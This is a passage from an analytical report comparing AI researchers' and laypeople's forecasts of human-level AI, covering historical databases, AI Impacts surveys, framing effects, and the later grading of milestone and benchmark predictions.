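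Merging the groups into researchers and non-experts gives a result close to that of 2012. On the implied counts, 13 of the 35 predictions by researchers (37%) fall 10 to 25 years ahead, against 8 of the 23 by non-experts (35%). Futurists are more optimistic than researchers as a whole and the other non-experts are less so, and these differences roughly cancel out. Non-experts still make more distant predictions, with 30% of theirs more than 75 years ahead, against 17% of researchers'. The 2012 finding may therefore have been partly right by accident, but only because "non-expert" combined people with very different views. Futurists are the closest group in the data to interested laypeople, although some of them write about the future for a living, and their dates resemble those of the AGI researchers.

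AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compared the dates each group predicted, using only predictions made since 2000. For each prediction, it recorded the first year by which the person seemed to claim that human-level AI would more likely than not exist. The median was 2033 for AGI researchers (13 predictions), 2051 for other AI researchers (16), 2031 for futurists (6) and 2101 for the rest (6). This method can make people seem more pessimistic than they are, because someone who says only that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

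Before 2000, AI researchers had predicted human-level AI sooner than futurists did. The median date was 1988 for seven researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. The researchers' median date passed without human-level AI, which is the closest the dataset comes to a test of accuracy. But most of the researchers made their predictions much earlier than the futurists, and people in different decades have tended to place AI a similar distance ahead. The gap may therefore reflect the timing of the predictions more than any difference in knowledge.

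### A poll from 1972

All these predictions came from people who chose to make them. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, instead reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The poll took place in 1972, though people often date it to 1973, when his article appeared. One question was how many years would pass before a computer showed intelligence at "adult human level".

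Michie published the answers only as a graph. The numbers come from *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that Armstrong published on Sotala's behalf:

| Years until human-level AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The responses add up to 63, so four of the 67 people apparently skipped the question. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) also counts 63 respondents. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that almost all of them expected to wait more than twenty years, but this is too strong, because 17 of the 63 (27%) chose twenty years or less. But the median answer was still fifty years, longer than in almost all the surveys over the next four decades.

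Volunteered predictions from the same era were much more optimistic. The cleaned dataset has six from before 1980, and all of them put AI less than thirty years away. The original database counted Michie's poll of 63 people as a single prediction, following the rule of taking the median expert. It apparently included the poll a second time because another paper had reported the same results. The poll therefore had about as much weight as two individuals' predictions.

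Sotala thought the poll gave some support to the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those who volunteer predictions. But he called it a single data point, and the comparison is rough because the poll seems to have offered only five answers. Someone who expected AI in 35 years would have had to choose between 20 and 50. Sotala tried to allow for this by sorting the database's predictions into the same five categories, and a clear difference remained.

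The poll also counters the joke that AI researchers have always said "twenty years", since not all of them said it in 1972. The typical answer was fifty years, which was too early, but much less wrong than the answers that pointed to 1982 or 1992. The 26 people who chose more than fifty years may still be right. Judged only by their published predictions, the researchers of that period would have seemed worse forecasters than they were.

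### Early dates get published

If early dates reach the public more often than late ones, we would expect published statements to differ from polls. AI Impacts gave several reasons why they might in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. A person who expects human-level AI in ten years has more cause for concern than one who expects it in a century, so she is more likely to write about it, and publishers are more likely to be interested. People also tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, though this would favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

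Some of the bias comes from the way people collect predictions. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The original MIRI database included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also had several estimates of 70 years from a group that someone had apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. Only the people who said "within 70 years" went into the database, so the figure of 70 came from the question.

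A more careful collector could avoid those mistakes, but a subtler version is hard to avoid. AI Impacts imagined ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing. The others will have no reason to mention it, so a person searching the books for predictions will find only the early ones.

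This bias affects surveys less. People usually agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and respondents are often anonymous, so they gain nothing by giving a striking opinion. AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias by comparing surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* reports that surveys of the time mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050, while individual predictions had a median in the 2030s. In about half of the matched comparisons, the survey date was later than expected, and in the rest there was little difference. AI Impacts put the overall effect at less than a decade in one place and around a decade in another, and called both figures rough.

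### Optimists enter the field

The other effect is selection bias. If people who expect AI to succeed soon are more likely to enter the field, researchers may give early dates because of views they already held, not because of anything they learned on the job. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts expected the effect to be even stronger among AGI researchers, who have chosen the most ambitious part of the field.

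Selection can create a large gap between the forecasts of AI researchers and outsiders without any difference in knowledge. Suppose people's hunches about the date of human-level AI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2110, with an average of 2070, and only the quarter who expect it before 2050 go to work on it. The average date is then 2040 inside the field and 2080 outside it. The field's average is 30 years earlier than the population's, and the outsiders' average is 10 years later. The smaller the field, the closer the outsiders are to the population average, and the more of the gap comes from the field's distance from that average.

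AI Impacts used the MIRI data to estimate roughly that the real gap is at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and at most several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on the six predictions by "others".

The same gaps would also appear if AGI researchers knew more. They might have seen progress that other people had missed, in which case their early dates would reflect expertise. AI Impacts acknowledged this possibility. The MIRI data can't distinguish it from selection, because either could produce early dates. Distinguishing them would require forecasts whose dates have passed, or a record of what researchers expected before they entered the field.

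Asking more researchers doesn't help either. A good survey can reduce publication bias, but everyone it reaches has already chosen to work on AI. That was true of the people in Michie's poll and of the 2,778 published AI researchers whom Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

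## The dates researchers and the public gave, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Such consistency is rare in this field, and it means a shift in the answers can't come from a change in the questions. The surveys measure what researchers expect, not whether they are right. We can compare them with the few surveys in which laypeople also gave dates to see which group expects human-level AI sooner.

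### What AI Impacts asked the researchers

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as in jury service. It also tells them to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

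This is a strict definition of human-level AI, since it isn't met if people still do even one task better or more cheaply. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, started from Müller and Bostrom's definition in designing the 2016 survey. They noted that their stricter version should produce later dates, other things being equal.

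A smaller, randomly chosen group of respondents instead got a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| When researchers answered | Number | Response rate | Even chance of AI doing all tasks | Even chance of AI doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
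| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The dates in the bottom row come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

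Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year isn't quite what "the median researcher" expects, though people often describe it that way. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2045 at 5%, 40% and 95%. The average is about 47%, so the reported year would be a little after 2045, even though one of them is almost certain it will arrive by then and another thinks that very unlikely.

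The all-tasks date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation for the larger shift is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But when Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 narrower tasks in both years, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. The date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The same events could reasonably shift a distant date more than a near one, but a forecast that changes by 48 years in little over a year had little evidence behind it.

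### Who answered

AI Impacts sent its first two surveys to authors at two leading machine learning conferences, and from 2023 it surveyed authors at six publication venues. People who think a lot about the future of AI might be more willing to reply. To limit this effect, AI Impacts described the subject in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part. Grace reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that only about 10% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. The researchers who replied in 2016 were also similar in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin to a sample of those who did not reply.

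The sample still has a few known imbalances, which probably make the reported dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to answer the 2023 survey, and those who answered expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

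The missing company staff may matter more. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that AI would set off explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common each view is, but 82% of the respondents in 2016 worked in universities, so this survey series mostly reflects the views of academic researchers.

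### Laypeople gave earlier dates in 2017 and 2018

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, surveyed about 200 AI experts, about 100 roboticists and more than 500 readers of a news website for *Expert and non-expert opinion about technological unemployment* (2017). He asked them all when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers.

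The laypeople expected human-level AI more than twenty years sooner than either group of experts. They also thought more occupations were at risk of automation, so they expected more of AI on both questions.

Grace and colleagues had surveyed only machine learning specialists, so they used Walsh's result to check whether people elsewhere in AI would disagree. They reported a tiny difference on a nearly identical question, to which their own respondents had answered 2057. Two surveys with different samples of experts therefore put human-level AI at about 2060, and Walsh's readers disagreed with both.

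Walsh's laypeople are similar to the interested laypeople in this report's question, because they were already reading about AI and they volunteered. This makes the comparison more relevant here than a poll of the general public, but the sample may be biased by self-selection, since a reader who thinks human-level AI is two centuries away has less reason to click on an article about it.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey of researchers, avoided that problem by polling 2,000 adults from the US general public in June 2018. They published the results as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked how likely it was that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%.

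The typical American in that survey thought human-level AI was slightly more likely than not by 2028. In 2016 the researchers had put the chance at 10% within nine years and 50% by 2061. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The public survey's definition was AI that does "almost all" tasks better than the median human, while the researchers' was AI that does "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. This difference seems unlikely to account for thirty years.

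Another weakness of the 54% is that people who have no idea whether something will happen may answer "fifty-fifty" to express their uncertainty. If many respondents did this for the ten-year question, the median would be near 50% even if hardly anyone believed human-level AI was ten years away. The 2028 date would then come mostly from the choice of ten years as the first deadline. If Zhang and Dafoe had asked about five years, they might have got a similar number and an even earlier date. Walsh avoided this problem by asking respondents for years, and his non-experts also gave earlier dates than researchers did.

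On the plainest reading of the claim, AI researchers in 2017 and 2018 placed the singularity further away than laypeople did.

### By 2026 the order had changed on some questions

More recent surveys of the public mostly measure whether people expect particular achievements by a particular year. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Of the adults, 39% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, compared with 91% of the staff.

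Here the insiders are far more confident than the public. But they work for a company whose business depends on fast progress, and not all of them do research, so they can't represent the field. Even among the public, about two in five US adults expect that within roughly four years AI will reach a level of scientific work that almost no person ever reaches.

Economists led by Ezra Karger, who helped create ForecastBench, found a much smaller difference between experts and the public. They described three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and asked 401 members of the public, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, and some other groups which was most likely. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, on the investment blog klementoninvesting, the answers were distributed similarly in every group. The experts and the public were slightly more likely than superforecasters to expect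 rapid progress.

On a narrower question, the public gave a much later date than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would reliably do software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median member of the public gave the same chance for 2037.

Laypeople gave earlier dates than researchers in 2017 and 2018, but later or similar ones in 2026. One possible reason is that researchers' forecasts moved earlier. Their all-tasks date came forward by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, which would have closed most of the 22-year gap between Walsh's AI experts and his readers if the readers' dates had stayed the same. The questions also changed. In 2018 the public was asked about machines that can do nearly everything, an idea people know from films. The 2026 questions covered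 things like eight-hour software tasks, which most people have never had reason to think about. Someone could expect machines to do nearly everything by 2035 and still give a later date than an expert for a software test. Asking the public the 2018 question again would help separate these explanations.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. AI Impacts tested for this in every survey. It asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of the event within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.

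Answers to both versions describe the same curve. A researcher who believes there is an even chance within 25 years should write "25" in the first version, and in the second should give less than 50% for 20 years and more than 50% for 50 years. AI Impacts splits people between the versions at random, so the two groups should produce about the same date.

In 2023, researchers who answered with years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who answered with probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is an average that weights the two groups equally. The two answers can't both be what researchers believe, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version of the question is more accurate.

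Nobody has a confirmed explanation. A list of deadlines that runs to 50 years may lead people to think 50 years is a reasonable time to wait, or people may find it easier to write down an early year than to commit to a high percentage.

Whatever its cause, this framing effect can't explain why laypeople gave earlier dates than researchers in either Walsh's survey or Zhang and Dafoe's. Walsh asked for years, which makes researchers' dates earlier, and his experts' dates were still two decades later than his readers'. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities, which makes researchers' dates later. If the public reacts to wording as researchers do, Americans would have given a date even earlier than 2028 if asked for years.

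### All tasks or all occupations

The other framing effect, from asking about tasks or occupations, is much larger. Researchers in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. By December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, from 104 in 2022, but a newspaper could still have reported either date as the year by which AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything.

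An occupation seems to be made of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then it's hard to see which occupation could be left. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and offer several possible reasons:

- Only the all-tasks question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before they reach the all-occupations question, respondents have to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may push the date back.
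- People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may answer about when employers will adopt the machines, in spite of the instruction.

Workers also decide which task comes next, so "every task" ought to include that decision. This weakens the argument that doing a job well takes more than doing each of its tasks well because someone has to choose the next task and answer for the result. That argument may still be true of jobs as people experience them.

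The 2016 data contain an odder version of the same problem. Researchers who had studied in North America expected machines to do every task better than people in 74 years, but to be able to do the job of an AI researcher only in 124 years. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. AI research is one of the tasks people do, so machines can't surpass people at every task decades before they can do AI research. Even if different people answered the two questions, AI Impacts divides respondents at random, so the groups' answers shouldn't be 50 or 79 years apart.

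The researchers may have thought their own work unusually hard to automate. When asked in the 2023 survey to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. US workers seem to share this tendency. Sacher and colleagues found that only 5% of them expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, although 39% of US adults expected it to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize by then. The tendency isn't universal, since over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do that much of their own work by 2030.

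### How the gaps compare

The dates in the table below come from the surveys described above. For answers given as a number of years, the date shown is the year of the survey plus that number.

| What differs | Earlier date | Later date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| News readers and AI experts (Walsh) | 2039 | 2061 | 22 |
| US public in 2018 and researchers in 2016 | About 2028 | 2061 | About 33 |
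| Researchers asked for years or for probabilities, 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 17 |
| Researchers asked about tasks or occupations, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| Researchers asked about tasks or occupations, 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |
| Researchers who studied in Asia or North America, 2016 | 2046 | 2090 | 44 |
| Researchers asked in 2023 or in 2022 | 2047 | 2060 | 13 |

The gap between researchers' and laypeople's dates is a little larger than the gap between the two ways of asking for a date, but much smaller than the gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations. Dates also differed more between researchers who studied on different continents than between Walsh's experts and his readers.

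Walsh put the same question to everyone, so wording can't have produced the 22-year gap he found unless it affects laypeople and experts differently. But because of framing effects, we can't take at face value the gap between a survey of researchers and a separate survey of the public. The 33-year gap in the second row comes from such a comparison, and different wording could shrink or widen it by decades. If Zhang and Dafoe had compared their result with the all-occupations date from 2016, the public's date would have been 110 years earlier than the researchers'.

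Laypeople's answers may be even more sensitive to wording, which would make such comparisons less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. The graduates gave much lower estimates when the question included examples of very unlikely events and their odds, and answers to different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. People whose answers depend this much on how a question is asked probably don't have firm views on when human-level AI will arrive, though risk is a different subject from timing and tiny probabilities are especially hard to judge.

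### How settled the researchers' views are

The wording of a question affects the dates researchers give, so they seem to make up their answers on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than work them out beforehand. Surveying more people doesn't remove this effect, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, and wording shifts the whole group in the same direction. The 2023 survey had nearly eight times as many respondents as the 2016 survey, but researchers still gave different dates when asked about tasks than when asked about occupations.

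Experience in the field doesn't seem to bring researchers closer to agreement either. In 2016, neither the years since a researcher had started a doctorate nor her citation count predicted the date she gave. Everyone in the sample had published at a leading conference, so this result doesn't show whether researchers differ from outsiders. But it suggests that a famous researcher's date is no better a guide to what the field expects than a junior colleague's.

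Researchers seem only partly aware of how much their dates differ. When AI Impacts asked some of them in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers. It pools the questions about tasks and occupations and recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. Researchers thought there was a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary than 2047 or 2116 alone, though it mixes each researcher's uncertainty with how much the answers depend on the question.

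Researchers gave much earlier dates in a poll that used a looser definition. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the researchers, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Even so, more than half said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The definition is not the only difference from AI Impacts' last survey, because the Cybernews poll had a small sample and came after almost two more years of fast progress.

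## The first AI forecasts that could be checked

As well as human-level AI, the AI Impacts surveys cover smaller milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or winning at poker. Researchers say when AI will be able to do each one. Some of the dates they gave have now passed, as have the dates in a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021 and in many questions on public forecasting sites.

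### When a milestone counts as met

The surveys ask when each task will be "feasible". Grace and colleagues define this to mean that one of the best-funded laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do the task, and they tell respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would want to. The definition suits a survey about technical progress, but it makes the forecasts hard to grade. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but if there hasn't been one, the task may be too hard or no laboratory may have tried it.

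Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 list in February 2023. He counted a forecast as right if a laboratory had publicly done the task within a year of the forecast date. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, so to allow for that extra year he checked what researchers had expected within five and a half. He used only the answers of respondents who had given years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, because the others had given probabilities for periods of ten years or more, none of which had ended.

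Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and was 90% confident that the right number was between 7 and 15. The researchers had the overall pace about right. Their median answers implied about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 that someone gets by saying 50% every time. They would have scored worse if they had placed every milestone one and a half times as far away (0.27) or closer by the same factor (0.29).

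The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. They had given eight milestones at least an even chance by then, and four of those happened, compared with six of the other 24. Luck alone would produce a split at least that good about one time in five. Levermore tested the same thing by shuffling the predicted dates among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31. He did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave every milestone a 31% chance, would have scored the same 0.21 as the researchers. Nobody could have known that total in advance, so the researchers deserve some credit for predicting the pace.

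AI improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. *Language models surprised us* describes the same pattern. Because the mistakes were related, the 32 milestones provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests would.

Levermore had no other group to compare the researchers with. AI Impacts had earlier tried similar questions on paid online workers to study the effect of wording, but Levermore did not score their answers. He suggested asking pundits, technical experts and professional forecasters about the same events. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from a score of 0.21 whether a well-read amateur would have done worse.

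### Two milestones that change the verdict

Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which respondents had given a date. If they gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he used 10% for any time in between. As a result, 24 of the 32 forecasts were treated as 10% or less. Drawing straight lines between the dates instead gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the milestone is unmet and 0.81 if it is met, so each time a grader changes a milestone with a 10% forecast from unmet to met, the average over the 32 forecasts worsens by 0.025.

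One of the tasks was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Levermore marked it unmet because he couldn't find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned such marks, and a teacher who graded two had given them 9 out of 20 or less. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Scott Alexander, a writer who was working on his own grading, said this surprised him because he thought essays were a central use of ChatGPT. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot passed, but it had come out after his cut-off. Counting the essay as met would have made the score 0.24.

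The other example is beating professional players at all Atari games, which Levermore also marked unmet. An earlier post, *Atari early*, had concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible, although the median respondent had given it only a 10% chance by 2021. If both the essay and the Atari games count as met, the researchers' score is 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

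Strict grading therefore makes the researchers look better, though one might expect the opposite. Levermore called his count conservative because laboratories may have been able to do things they hadn't announced.

A ruling can also change the count without changing the score. Levermore first marked StarCraft as met, then reversed this when Alexander pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. He also changed his ruling on whether AI could explain its moves in a computer game, from unmet to met. The count stayed at ten, but the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft reversal didn't affect the score because that forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

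Some disputes were about what a milestone meant. One required an AI to write a sorting program in Python, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of the quicksort method at work. Zach Stein-Perlman, of AI Impacts, thought that language models didn't qualify, because they had been trained on public code that included quicksort programs. Levermore took the restriction to cover only what the system receives after training. Both readings are reasonable, and it's too late to ask the respondents which they meant.

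### The 2022 list

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander compared the 2016 dates with those from the 2022 survey, which used the same wording. The table shows some of the milestones and the year by which researchers thought there was an even chance of reaching each one.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When met, in Alexander's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
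| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual but open-ended questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
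| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander was very impressed by the 2016 answers. By his count, six milestones came earlier than expected and six later, and only one (Angry Birds) fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The 2022 answers were much worse. Nine milestones came before the predicted date and none after it, and researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.

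The first of those comparisons is unfair because Alexander graded the list in 2023, when the earliest date on it was still a year away, so no milestone could have been late yet. The eight surprises are better evidence. If researchers gave each of 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon, they should have expected about three at most. But the surprises weren't independent, because Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT alone, released three months after the survey closed, had met five new milestones. Researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

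Other milestones had been met before the survey began, but AI Impacts left the old list unchanged so that the surveys could be compared. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series champion, yet researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that this would happen in 2027. Alexander considered whether they might have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so thought they had misunderstood the question. But he noted that they gave similar answers for the ChatGPT milestones, which had not yet been met.

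The more likely explanation is that AI is a large field and most researchers know only part of it. Someone who works on computer vision may not follow poker programs. *Scientific American* had reported the poker result, so a layperson who read science news could have known more about this question than the typical researcher.

Nearly the same kind of people did very well in 2016 and very badly in 2022. Alexander suspects that they pick an interval that sounds reasonable. If they say "about six years" for any problem that is hard but not hopeless, they will answer 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the first group will seem much more accurate than the second, though neither knew anything about the date. Between the surveys, the forecast for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated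 the same intervals, and not at all if they had kept the same dates.

The answers also cluster on round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Careful thought about tasks as different as Lego, pop songs and speech transcription seems unlikely to produce the same figure each time.

Alexander's gradings sometimes conflict. His table for 2016 counts transcribing speech and filming a scene from a new angle as achieved, but his table for 2022 counts both as unmet. Under the stricter gradings, four milestones on the 2016 list would count as early instead of six.

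Researchers' forecasts may prove least accurate for the hardest tasks. In the 2023 survey, they still thought AI would need 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a forecast from January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. With five months left, the forecast already seemed to have failed, though the outcome proved more ambiguous on a closer look. Even if the question takes a few more years to settle, 2045 was probably much too late, and 2066 certainly seems so.

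### Paid forecasters and a mathematics test

Forecasts of benchmark scores take less judgment to grade. In August 2021 Steinhardt, who teaches at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The two that became well known were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and image classification on deliberately misleading pictures.

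The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected a score of 52% by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, whose group had made the benchmark, because he had expected slower progress. The 2022 results were even more surprising.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

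The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, Steinhardt (2022) said that progress on MATH was much faster than predicted. In one year, Google's Minerva system had reached almost exactly the score the forecasters expected after four. By 2025 the best systems scored over 97% on a selection of 500 MATH problems.

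The forecasters had some excuse, because the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question and the site limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, and had let them give any range they liked. That group saw only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that level in 2022.

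Steinhardt concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off than the forecasters. He had thought the forecasters too bold, he considered himself bolder than most of his colleagues, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities. He may well be right, but no researchers had written down predictions for the same date, so the claim that outsiders had beaten them rested on his memory of his own views and on informal conversations.

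### A researcher makes his own forecasts

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probabilities for AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the actual scores, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both were close to the middle of his forecasts. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score was at the 66th.

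The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. He ranked Hypermind's forecasters last, although they had done well on MATH. The MMLU result fell far outside their range, even though they had a month longer than he did and he had already said publicly that their figure looked too low. He ranked the AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament above its superforecasters, but only provisionally, because their questions were about 2024.

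He had reversed his view of a year earlier and now thought that experts could forecast well if they had some training and a reason to be accurate. He suspected that the experts he had heard making predictions in hallways hadn't been trying very hard, and that those who register a forecast are more likely to be right. His own success covers only two questions, and he made those forecasts just after the Minerva result, when anyone paying attention had learned to expect large jumps.

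His reasoning gives better evidence of expertise than two good results could. He had listed ways researchers might raise the MATH score, such as training on more mathematics or having the system write out its steps more carefully, and guessed what each would add. Few laypeople could have written that list. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and he puts the actual gain at 18. But he was partly lucky to come that close. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and the method he expected to help most didn't count because its developers had used data that the rules didn't allow.

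A commenter who had taken part in two of the contests said he had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public, so he had stayed out of that question. People who work in AI sometimes hear results early, and if a contest doesn't exclude them, their early knowledge will count as forecasting skill.

Some later forecasts of benchmarks were very close. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey, open from November 2024 to January 2025, that collected predictions from 421 people for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running, which raised the score to 24% and left later respondents a much smaller gain to predict.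 Respondents overestimated progress on a test of repairing software (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a test of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual). Both misses were smaller than the one on MATH in 2022, but the cybersecurity miss was about twice the size of that year's miss on MMLU.

### The record of the open platforms

Anyone can register and make forecasts on Metaculus, and most users are not AI researchers. The site combines their forecasts into a Community Prediction, which is a median, and a Metaculus Prediction. The latter gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, much as the Good Judgment Project's algorithm did.

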